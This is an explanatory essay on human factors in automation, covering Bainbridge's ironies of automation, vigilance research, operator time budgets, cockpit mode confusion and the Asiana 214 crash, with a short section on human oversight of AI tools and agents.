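# Why speeding up automation can leave human operators behind: critiques of human-machine teaming

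## The argument and its terms

In human-machine teaming, a person and an automated system depend on each other to do one task. Airline crews work this way with flight computers, as do the people who monitor power stations, chemical plants and traffic networks. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have long argued over a drawback of these arrangements. When automation acts too fast, takes over too much of the work or is introduced too soon for people to adapt, the operator (the person responsible for the system's work) may lose skill, misread what the machine is doing and respond too late.

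An invented case illustrates the terms. Marta runs the night shift in the control room of a city waterworks. Her screens show pressures, flows and reservoir levels. She decides which pumps to start, and when the pressure in a main gets too high, she adjusts a valve from her console. Then the company installs new software that reads the same sensors, predicts where water will run short, starts the pumps, sets the valves and logs every action, all within seconds. Marta is still responsible for the water supply, but on most nights she touches nothing. The company gives her a day of training on the new screens and postpones training on the software's fallback modes until next year.

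Eight months later, a pressure sensor sticks at a low reading. The software acts on this reading and drives the pumps harder, so the real pressure climbs. When a second sensor gives a different reading, the software switches to a fallback mode that holds the pumps at their last speed, sounds an alarm and leaves the rest to the operator.

### From running the pumps to supervising them

Marta's job has become supervisory control, which means she sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe operators who set a computer's starting conditions, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop, sensing the effects of its actions and correcting for them without a person in between. Such a system needs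 less manual control, but it still depends on the operator's decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them.

Degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does. The psychologist Christopher Wickens, writing with Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, bases it on how much authority the machine has and how late in the task it comes in. This scheme divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Marta's old software stopped after the first stage. The new version continues through the last, opening valves without her approval. A more cautious version might have recommended a setting and waited for her to accept it. The measure can rank the new software above the cautious version, but not show by how much. It also gives no clear rank between a system that analyses everything but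 never acts and one that analyses little but acts alone.

When the alarm sounds, Marta lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. She sees one high reading and one low one, but she does not know that the low one is false, so she cannot foresee that the main will burst if the pumps keep running. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, uses a definition of team situation awareness that requires every member to have the awareness needed for their own responsibilities. The software's log holds most of what Marta needs, but under this definition, information elsewhere in the team does not help if the member who needs it lacks it.

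Whether Marta and the software are a team depends on the definition. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines human-machine teaming as a partnership that pursues a shared objective through interaction and communication. It rates the machine's autonomy as low to medium in human-machine teaming, and as high only in human-autonomy and human-AI teaming. The National Academies count an AI system as a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members.

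In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) define a machine teammate more strictly. It must have the authority to act, and it must communicate, convey its intentions and share an understanding of the task with the person. The two must also depend on each other. They contrast an autopilot, which a pilot sets much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, with an autonomous wingman, which the pilot has to trust in a dangerous mission. Marta's software has something like the wingman's freedom to act but explains its actions no better than the autopilot. The critique applies under any of these definitions, because it covers any case where a person is responsible for work that a machine mostly does.

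### The chain of the argument

Critics argue that when automation takes over routine work, operators practise less and follow the process less closely. Organisations keep them for the rare failures that the automation cannot handle, which demand more skill than the routine work did and leave less time to use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had set out the core of this argument by 1983 as the "ironies of automation".

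The remaining failures are harder partly because software that handles every ordinary fault leaves only the extraordinary ones to the person. A controller that keeps correcting for a fault also hides the early signs of it, and the alarm may come only when the controller can no longer correct for it. At the waterworks, the pressure had been climbing for some time before Marta heard anything.

Wickens gives two reasons why operators become less involved. One is complacency, where operators rely too much on the automation and miss what is happening. The other is what psychologists call the generation effect, which is that people remember an action better if they chose it themselves. Marta has set no valves tonight, so she has only a vague idea of their positions.

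Neither effect follows from automation alone, and research on driving suggests that much depends on what people do with the attention it saves them. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, reports that situation awareness was worse than in manual driving when drivers took up other tasks, both with cruise control that adjusts speed to the traffic and with highly automated driving. A driver with cruise control still has to attend to the road, whereas the driver of a highly automated car can turn to something else, "for better or worse". The link between more automation and less involvement is therefore conditional, and it would be weaker in a control room where the operator had reason to keep looking.

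### What "speeding up" can mean

"Speeding up automation" can refer to three different changes. Faster action means the machine completes each decision or step in less time, as when the new software raises the pumps in seconds where Marta took minutes. Wider automation means more of the task passes from the person to the machine. Faster rollout means new functions arrive sooner than training and procedures can follow, as when the waterworks put off its course.

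People have long worried about how automation is rolled out. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that government and industry seemed to adopt computer technology simply because it was available, whether or not anyone yet knew how to design for it. Peter Hancock describes people and their tools as adapting to each other, each on its own time scale. He later used differences in speed to argue against human-machine teaming itself.

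Evidence about one of these changes is not evidence about another. Suppose an experiment compares a machine that recommends with a machine that acts, both at the same speed, and people take over badly from the one that acts. That finding concerns wider automation and gives no reason to expect trouble from a machine that does the same share of the work twice as fast. If a firm introduces a tool before anyone has learned to use it, and the resulting errors disappear after three months of practice, the rollout was at fault. Accidents are harder to interpret than experiments because a real upgrade often changes everything at once. An investigator at the waterworks would find that Marta responded late but would struggle to say which change was responsible.

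### How the troubles feed one another

Skill loss is the decline, through lack of practice, of an ability a person once had. An unformed skill is one the person never developed, as with a trainee who joins the waterworks after the upgrade and never runs the pumps. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a system is in and the mode the operator believes it is in. For example, Marta thinks the software is still regulating the valves, but it has switched to its fallback mode and stopped. Operator lag is the delay between a machine's action or failure and the operator's effective response. A quick response to the wrong problem does not end the lag.

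Each of these can make the others worse:

- Lost skill lengthens the lag directly, since a rusty operator takes longer to choose and carry out an action. It also invites mode confusion. An operator who runs the pumps every night knows how pressure ought to behave, and notices when the behaviour does not fit the mode she has in mind.
- Mode confusion lengthens the lag because the operator starts by solving a problem she does not have. It can cost skill too, if managers react to a botched intervention by telling staff to leave the controls alone.
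- Lag breeds mode confusion when the machine changes state again while the operator is still working out the previous change. And an operator who keeps arriving late gives the organisation a reason to automate that function as well, which takes away more of her practice.

This argument reasons about mechanisms, and the strength of each link has to be measured. But the last link has a counterpart in regulations on how long a person may take.

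### The time budget

The time budget is the time left to intervene before an outcome can no longer be changed. The operator can prevent the outcome only if

**time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available.**

The left side is the operator lag and the right side is the time budget. Made-up figures for the waterworks, in minutes, show how each sense of speeding up can violate the condition by itself.

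| | Before the upgrade | Faster action only | Wider automation only | Faster rollout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Understand | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Decide | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Act | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Operator lag** | **7** | **7** | **13** | **13** |
| **Time budget** | **12** | **5** | **12** | **12** |

With faster action, Marta is as good as she ever was, but the pumps raise the pressure so quickly that she no longer has the seven minutes she needs. With wider automation, she has as much time as before but is slower at every step, because she is out of practice and out of the loop, meaning she no longer follows what the system is doing well enough to step in promptly. With faster rollout, she takes longer only because she has to work out a mode that nobody has taught her. Training would solve the problem with faster rollout but not the one with faster action,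 which requires a limit on how hard the software may drive the pumps.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies a stricter version of the condition to reactor operators. For any manual action that a plant's safety analysis relies on, the NRC (2016) asks the applicant to show that the time available exceeds the time required, with a margin for uncertainty. The applicant finds the time available by analyzing how the plant behaves in the event, and the time required by breaking the operator's work into steps as small as acknowledging an alarm, selecting a procedure or checking that a valve is open. The time required must include diagnosis, communication and travel.

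One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single credible operator error. If Marta would take three minutes to discover and undo opening the wrong valve, she really needed ten minutes before the upgrade, which still fitted within the twelve available. The NRC would still have examined her case closely, because its staff give more scrutiny to actions with limited margin, such as those with less than thirty minutes between the time required and the time available.

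The NRC requires crews to confirm time estimates by performing the actions in real time on a simulator that reproduces the plant. Each crew must finish within the time available, including margin. The plant must then keep monitoring whether its operators retain the skill. The NRC also warns that the time intervals in an older industry standard came from tests with analog controls and may not hold for newer control rooms, so an upgrade can make a plant's old estimates obsolete. Where no manual strategy works, the NRC tells applicants to consider automation.

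All of this assumes that somebody has foreseen the event and written down a sequence of actions that can be timed. Nobody may have foreseen a stuck sensor that triggers a little-known fallback mode, and then there is no reliable estimate of how long an operator would need to understand what is happening.

### The case for automation

On ordinary nights, which are nearly all of them, the new software runs the waterworks better than Marta did. Wickens lists performance in routine circumstances first among the benefits of automation, along with lower workload. Lyons and colleagues add that autonomous systems often compute faster and more broadly than people and have better sensors, so in theory a smaller force could carry out the same military mission. They also cite novice chess players who outplayed masters with a program's help. This example shows how much a program can help a weak player,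 but it leaves open what the player contributes.

Lower workload improves safety as well as comfort. The NRC warns that overloaded crews may finish a task too late or miss it altogether, and that even a crew that finishes on time under high load has little room for a further complication. But its guidance also warns that too little work can lead to inattention in highly automated plants. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, at least in cars. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found that partial automation produced a suboptimal workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

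Automation sometimes has to act faster than a person can. If a main could burst ninety seconds after a fault, no amount of practice would make Marta's seven-minute response fast enough, and only an automatic relief valve would give useful protection. Critics of speeding up automation have to account for failures like this.

Improving routine performance does not have to worsen performance in a failure. Wickens calls the trade-offs "far from inevitable" and considers it perhaps too simple to model routine performance, failure performance, workload and situation awareness as all changing together. In 2010, he and his co-workers reported that raising the degree of automation to improve routine work did not necessarily harm the response to failure.

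Wickens suggests that clear displays might protect that response, as might training in the automation's logic and in expecting the unexpected. He cites an experiment by David Kaber and others in which people supervised a remotely operated rover with adaptive automation. The National Academies define this as automation that changes its own level according to time, the person's performance or state, or other preset features. Sounds and visual cues about the automation improved the operators' performance and reduced their loss of situation awareness. For Marta, the equivalent might be a screen that shows both sensors side by side with the current mode in large letters, and a yearly drill in the fallback mode. Wickens calls the evidence on displays "hints", which is about as strong a claim as it supports.

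## Why people make poor monitors, 1948 to 1983

During the Second World War, British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He found that people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, which is the job automation later gave to many operators.

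### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a kind of clock, whose hand moved round the dial one step at a time and, rarely, two. Military personnel watched it for up to two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly until the end of the session.

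Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement and have since found it in a wide range of tasks. The chapter cites a 1974 analysis in which at least half of the decline occurred in the first 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025) that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The telephone message included an instruction to try harder, but the interruption probably helped more than the instruction did.

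Later researchers worked out which features of a task matter, and the National Research Council's chapter gathers them into one expression:

**P = f(M, S, U, B, C)**

A watcher's performance (P) depends on the sense involved (M), how much the signal stands out (S), how uncertain the watcher is about when and where it will appear (U), the background of non-signal events (B) and the complexity of the task (C). Nobody has worked out the function, so P = f(M, S, U, B, C) serves as a checklist. People do better with sounds than with sights, and better with signals that are strong, long-lasting or frequent.

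People who have to inspect thirty flashes a minute instead of five miss more of the bright ones, even when the proportion of bright flashes stays the same. Several researchers consider this event rate the most powerful factor of all. The finding is an early reason to worry about faster machines, since a machine that produces more output per minute also gives its human checker more to inspect. However, the experiments used simple flashes and tones, and checking a machine's decisions is a different kind of work.

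### Missing a signal or declining to report it

A watcher can miss a signal because she cannot tell it from the background, or because she has become reluctant to report anything doubtful. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that a signal makes and the average impression that a non-signal makes, divided by the spread of those impressions:

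**d′ = (signal mean − non-signal mean) / standard deviation**

A watcher's criterion is how strong an impression she needs before she reports a signal. A stricter criterion reduces both correct detections and false alarms, whereas a drop in sensitivity reduces correct detections without a matching fall in false alarms.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether a watcher's sensitivity or criterion changes during a watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Raja Parasuraman later concluded that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies.

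Klein and Feltmate report that researchers have recently challenged the sensitivity result again, partly because people in these studies make so few false alarms. A simpler possibility is that the watcher stops looking for a while. Someone who has looked away or whose mind has wandered makes neither detections nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

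The dispute affects which remedy is likely to help. A watcher with a stricter criterion may have reasonably learned how rare signals are, and more frequent signals might loosen the criterion again. If the watcher has stopped looking, they need a break or something else to do.

### Dividing the work by who does it better

While psychologists were measuring the decrement, engineers needed a rule for deciding which jobs to automate. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a plan for research on American air traffic control, compared the abilities of people and machines in what became known as the Fitts list. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines are better at working fast, applying force, repeating tasks without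 tiring and calculating. The obvious rule was to give each job to whichever did it better.

The report held that people are "extremely poor monitors" of machines and that designers might give machines, rather than people, the main responsibility for monitoring. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that commissioned the report, drew attention to this view in his foreword. He expected readers to disagree and wanted research to settle the question.

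In practice the rule tended to leave people the monitoring anyway. If machines do the routine work and people are there for improvisation and judgement, people have nothing to do until something goes wrong, and someone has to notice when it does. A second machine can monitor the first, but it can fail too, and then a person has to monitor the second machine. Each time engineers find another task that a machine does better, the person's share shrinks, and the rule gives them no reason to ask whether the remaining tasks make a workable job.

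### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, of University College London, addressed that question in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and flight decks. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

Bainbridge starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator every task they cannot think how to automate, which can produce an arbitrary collection of duties with little thought given to how anyone will carry them out. Broadly, the operator has to watch the automatic system and either take over or call for help when it fails.

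Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator who moves a process to a new level makes few adjustments, and the process settles there smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. According to Bainbridge, people lose the finer points of this skill, such as how far and when to turn a control, if they do not use it. An operator who has spent years watching may therefore be a beginner again. If the pressure swings after he moves a valve, he cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the valve, and correcting his own errors adds to his workload. He takes over only when something is wrong, which is when he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

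The operator also has to diagnose the fault, which requires knowing how the plant behaves. Operators learn this only by acting on the process and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. They also recall what they know more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never have those skills. She recognised this problem of unformed skill before most of that generation had started work.

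Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over from a machine in a hurry has no time to do so and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge relied on Mackworth for her argument about monitoring. If people cannot keep watching a quiet display for more than about half an hour, an automatic alarm has to watch it instead, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

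Bainbridge's most serious objection was that monitoring a computer's decisions is "an impossible task", even for a person who never tires. The company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it makes them well. The computer works faster, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, so the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator's judgement is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting its decisions.

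She also considered the operator's job among the worst kinds of work, because it is boring and carries responsibility but gives the operator no chance to acquire the skill that responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators who rarely have to step in learn almost nothing from daily work.

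### What she argued and what others had measured

Bainbridge reported no experiments of her own. She built the argument from other people's findings, and these support some parts better than others.

The contrast between smooth and clumsy control comes from several studies of process operators, but as she describes them, they compared beginners with experienced people and did not follow experienced people through years of monitoring. Her claim that a long-serving monitor turns back into a beginner is therefore an inference, which later researchers have tested on pilots and others. The night-shift story is a single case. She also admitted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it because the figures were hard to interpret.

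Bainbridge's claim that such monitoring is "humanly impossible" goes well beyond Mackworth's results, which showed detection of signals falling by about 10 percent in half an hour. That decline might still be too much in a plant where one missed signal could kill someone.

The research Bainbridge cited on computer assistance was mixed. In one study, people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In a third, pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Bainbridge concluded that assistance is most useful when the workload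 is high, so she was not arguing against automation in general.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge recommended alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms, with some analysis of what they meant, since a wall of flashing red lights confuses people. She also recommended that the system watch for unusual movement in the process, because an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. The Fitts list included gradual failure as a human advantage, but Bainbridge did not want computers to fail gradually, because obvious failures are easier to catch. Others had proposed artificial signals to keep watchers alert. She warned that if those signals were fake computer failures, operators would stop trusting the system.

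She matched the response to the speed of the failure:

- If a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down.
- If there is less time than that, a few responses that the operator has practised until they are automatic may buy some more. When even these take too many steps, machines should do part of the work.
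- If the failure takes only seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers cannot provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

This is close to the time budget condition that nuclear regulators now apply.

Bainbridge also proposed that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a speed that the operators can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Whether an effective check justifies the lost efficiency depends on how valuable the speed was, and she offered no way to calculate that.

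To preserve skill, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that was not possible, they should practise on simulators. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should cover general strategies for solving problems as well as set procedures. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

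People remember information better when they have to work out what it means, so operators might learn less about the plant from a display that makes everything clear at a glance. Bainbridge presented this as speculation, and it conflicts with the hope that clear displays will keep operators involved.

### Does the task create the decrement?

Thirty years later, the psychologist Peter Hancock questioned whether the vigilance decrement reveals a human weakness. *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) compares the decrement to an iatrogenic disease, meaning one caused by medical treatment. Somebody else decides what counts as a signal and then makes the observer stare at a display until one comes. Hancock regards a drop in the observer's attention as an appropriate adjustment to bad conditions, and he holds that the display's designers are responsible for improving them.

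Much of the older evidence fits his view. Mackworth could remove the decrement with a break or feedback, which would be odd if it were a fixed limit on what people can do. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which Adams and his co-workers had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decrement. But those people missed signals throughout, so they were not good monitors even without a decrement. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal onward. A more complex task can therefore remove the decrement or make it worse, and researchers have not fully explained why.

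Practice can help too. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they detected the signal automatically, and their performance held steady throughout the session. People who train with frequent signals also do better afterwards when signals are rare. A plant could use both findings, although its operators would need to know in advance what to look for.

Studies of real occupations are less encouraging. *The dangers of occupational vigilance* (Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer, 2026) reviewed twelve studies from military work, healthcare, nuclear operations, air traffic control and lifeguarding. Performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes, and expertise and working memory affected how much. Among lifeguards, experience reduced the decline but never eliminated it.

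These studies show that the problem affects more than students watching clocks, but they cannot refute Hancock. Most relied on laboratory simulations, and an experiment that requires people to monitor something will produce the decrement whether the cause is human attention or the requirement itself. A better test would compare operators who must watch one display with operators who choose where to look and what to check. Earlier research on nuclear control rooms suggests that experienced staff do compensate by making these choices, using their knowledge of the plant and its procedures.

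Hancock's objection only partly undermines Bainbridge's argument. Like Hancock, Bainbridge blamed designers, and several of her remedies change the task. If he is right, she overstated the case by calling it "impossible" to monitor a quiet process, since people might manage it in a better-designed job. But his objection doesn't affect her point about checking a faster computer, because that point doesn't depend on people losing attention.

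### From control rooms to AI oversight

In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) take nearly the opposite position to Hancock's. They suspect that biology limits how long people can monitor well, and that training and motivation cannot raise that limit very far. They call this an open question and grant that task structure, experience and feedback all affect how much performance declines over time.

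Part of their case rests on the twelve-study review, which has the same lead author as their paper. They take its large effect sizes to mean that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. The statistic used, partial eta squared, doesn't support that conclusion because it leaves out the variation that other factors account for.

Motivation is also harder for them to explain than they suggest. In an editorial on new vigilance research, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) describe studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. This need not contradict Mackworth's finding that urging people to pay attention did nothing, since telling someone to try harder does not make a task more interesting. *Advances in vigilance research* concludes that, after more than 75 years of study, no single theory explains the decline.

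The two sides propose similar remedies. Hancock wants work systems that spare people enforced monitoring, and Sharpe and colleagues want machines to take more of the load where attention is weakest. Sharpe and colleagues apply this to AI tools that read medical scans, sort patients by urgency or detect faults in industrial processes. A person who used to search for problems now checks the tool's output. They argue that the more reliable the tool becomes, the less prepared that person will be for its mistakes. In a team, each member may also assume that a colleague or the AI will catch an error.

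These extrapolations are reasonable but so far mostly untested. Sharpe and colleagues say that studies of people supervising diagnostic AI are still needed, and they know of very little research on teams. Researchers also have not agreed on how long anyone should monitor without a break, although the question goes back to Mackworth's clock.

People who work with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are busier than Mackworth's airmen were. They write instructions, read results and approve actions, so there may be no long quiet stretch in which their attention can fade. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee such agents, warns that someone can do all of this while giving only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. Bainbridge's operators, who wrote down numbers without noticing what they were, are a closer precedent for this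 than the airmen.

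## Mode confusion in cockpits, ships and cars, from 1988

A person can watch a machine closely and still misread it, because the same action can have different effects in different modes. A mode is a setting that determines how a system behaves and responds to its controls. Caps Lock, for example, changes the mode of a keyboard, and someone who forgets it is on will type capitals by mistake. A typist sees this mistake at once, but a pilot who makes the same kind of mistake may not notice for a minute or more.

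Engineers use modes so that a few knobs and buttons can control many functions. As they automated more of each flight, they added more modes, including some that begin without a command from the pilot, who still has to keep track of them. For example, an autopilot set to climb to 5,000 feet switches to levelling off a few hundred feet below that height.

### Surprises in computerised cockpits

In *Human Factors of Advanced Technology ("Glass Cockpit") Transport Aircraft* (1989), Earl Wiener reported on three years of research with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was an early airliner with computer screens in place of many dials, and the crews generally liked it. But more than half of those he surveyed said the automation still surprised them, even after they had been flying the aircraft for some time.

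To find the causes of these surprises, Nadine Sarter and David Woods put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight for *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994). The flight was designed to test their understanding of the flight management system, the computer that plans and guides the route. The pilots handled standard situations well, but they had gaps in their knowledge of the system and sometimes lost track of the active mode. These problems could matter in an unusual situation with little time.

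The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, gave its automation more authority. Sarter and Woods surveyed 167 A320 pilots, later tested others in a simulator, and found mode errors and surprises with this aircraft too. They also found more opportunities for pilots to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They thought this might be because the automation did more on its own.

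None of these studies shows how often mode confusion endangers a flight. The surveys counted surprises, most of which presumably ended harmlessly, and Sarter and Woods built their simulated flights around known trouble spots.

Pilots also learn much about their automation after they start using it. In a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, William Bramble of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cited a 2012 study of how pilots learn their automatic systems. Sixty percent of the pilots did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding until they had flown passengers for about three months. They estimated that 42 percent of their learning came from this experience rather than the classroom.

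### How a belief and the true mode diverge

A hypothetical autopilot with four modes shows how an experienced pilot can be taken by surprise. The pilot sets a target height and turns a wheel to choose how fast the aircraft climbs.

| Current mode | Pilot turns the wheel | Aircraft nears the target | Aircraft reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Climb, armed** (will level off) | New climb rate, same mode | Changes to Capture | – |
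| **Capture** (levelling off) | Changes to Climb, unarmed | – | Changes to Level |
| **Level** | No effect | – | – |
| **Climb, unarmed** (will not level off) | New climb rate, same mode | No effect | No effect |

The mode changes automatically from "Climb, armed" to "Capture". Turning the wheel during the climb only alters the climb rate, but in Capture it cancels the levelling off.

Suppose the target is 5,000 feet and the pilot has a simpler idea of the system, in which the aircraft climbs until it reaches the target and the wheel only changes the rate of climb.

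| Event | True mode | Mode the pilot believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Climb begins | Climb, armed | Climb, armed |
| Aircraft passes 4,700 feet | Capture | Climb, armed |
| Pilot turns the wheel for a gentler climb | Climb, unarmed | Climb, armed |
| Aircraft passes 5,000 feet | Climb, unarmed | Level |

The pilot's belief is already wrong at 4,700 feet, but the error is harmless because the aircraft would still level off. It becomes dangerous when the pilot turns the wheel, because the aircraft then climbs through 5,000 feet, possibly into the path of another aircraft, while the pilot thinks it is level.

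In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), the computer scientist John Rushby showed how to search for such traps. He described the real system and the operator's idea of it as two sets of states, each with rules for moving from one state to another. A program called a model checker then applied the possible events to both and looked for sequences after which the two no longer matched. Rushby used this method on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner and found a trap much like the invented one, in which a pilot's adjustment cancelled the levelling off.

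The invented autopilot is small enough to check by hand. It has four modes, but the pilot thinks it has two, so there are eight possible pairs of true mode and believed mode. If the autopilot starts in "Climb, armed" and the pilot believes it is in that mode, the events in the first table can produce five of these pairs, including one where the pilot believes the aircraft is level but it is still climbing. If engineers disable the wheel during Capture, only three pairs can occur and the aircraft always levels off, but the pilot can no longer use the wheel to keep climbing when air traffic control clears the aircraft to go higher.

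Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann included the display in the method they set out in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). They checked whether an operator could use the display and what they had learned to tell which relevant state the machine was in and what it would do next. If the invented autopilot's screen showed only "Climb" in both climbing modes, even a pilot who never looked away could not know whether the aircraft would level off. Separate labels for the two modes would make it possible to tell.

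These checks can show that a dangerous misunderstanding is possible, but not how likely it is. They also require someone to write down what operators believe, which may differ from the manual and vary between operators.

### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. The captain flying the aircraft was training on the 777, and his instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time. The NTSB's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), traces the loss of speed to the trainee's "faulty mental model" of the automation.

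The aircraft was too high and the trainee wanted to descend faster. He selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to a height the pilot has set. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that he had apparently forgotten setting that height to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case he had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already well below that, so the automation began a climb.

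The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This stopped the climb, but it also put the autothrottle, which adjusts the engines' thrust automatically, into hold mode. In this mode, the autothrottle does not move the levers or control the speed. The trainee believed that it would start controlling the speed again once he released the levers, and that it would in any case add power if the aircraft became too slow. The autothrottle could add power at low speed, but not in hold mode.

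Albright reproduces long passages of the report in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, including the time of each event. The intervals below are calculated from those times.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 84 | The automation enters flight level change and thrust begins to rise |
| 77 | The thrust levers reach idle and the autothrottle changes to hold |
| 35 | The aircraft passes 500 feet at its target speed of 137 knots, with the levers still at idle |
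| 27 | Speed falls below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing |
| 18 | The aircraft passes 200 feet at about 120 knots |
| 11 | A low-speed alert sounds at 114 knots |
| 7 | The instructor pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 0 | The aircraft hits the seawall at 106 knots |

Tests suggested that the crew could have avoided hitting the ground by abandoning the landing 11 seconds before impact, but probably not later. They therefore had about 66 seconds to add power after the autothrottle changed to hold, but took about 70.

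For much of that time, the airspeed did not reveal the problem, because the aircraft had been flying too fast and idle thrust initially slowed it as the trainee wanted. The speed fell below its target only after the aircraft passed 500 feet, which left 24 seconds to notice and respond. The instructor recalled seeing the low speed at about 200 feet, with roughly seven seconds left, and wondering whether the autothrottle was working. He pushed the levers forward about 11 seconds later. Mode confusion had used up most of the available time, and confusion about roles may have used up the rest. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the two captains may each have expected the other to abandon the landing.

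The crew also came close to restoring the speed control by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning the instructor's back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode, but the instructor turned off only the trainee's. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation notes that Boeing's crew manuals did not mention this way of resetting the autothrottle.

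Other pilots also misunderstood the system. Investigators asked other Asiana captains who trained pilots what the autothrottle would do in this situation. Some answered correctly, one predicted that the levers would advance when the pilot released them, and another did not know. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana pilots since 2006 said he had learned only in 2012 that hold mode gave no protection against low speed. In an article published by Informa Markets, a participant in the NTSB's deliberations recalled asking the head of 777 training at a large US airline how well pilots had understood the system before the crash, and being told that they had not understood it well at all.

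The NTSB, Boeing and Asiana disagreed about how much the design was to blame for the accident. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists the crew's poor management of the descent first among the probable causes, ahead of the unintended loss of speed control. The contributing factors it lists include the complexity of the automation, the inadequate description of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, and fatigue. Boeing "strongly refuted" the finding on complexity, according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*. Asiana argued that the aircraft should have been designed to keep its speed in hold mode. The Associated Press, in a report carried by KQED, said that US and European regulators had previously warned Boeing about the problem.

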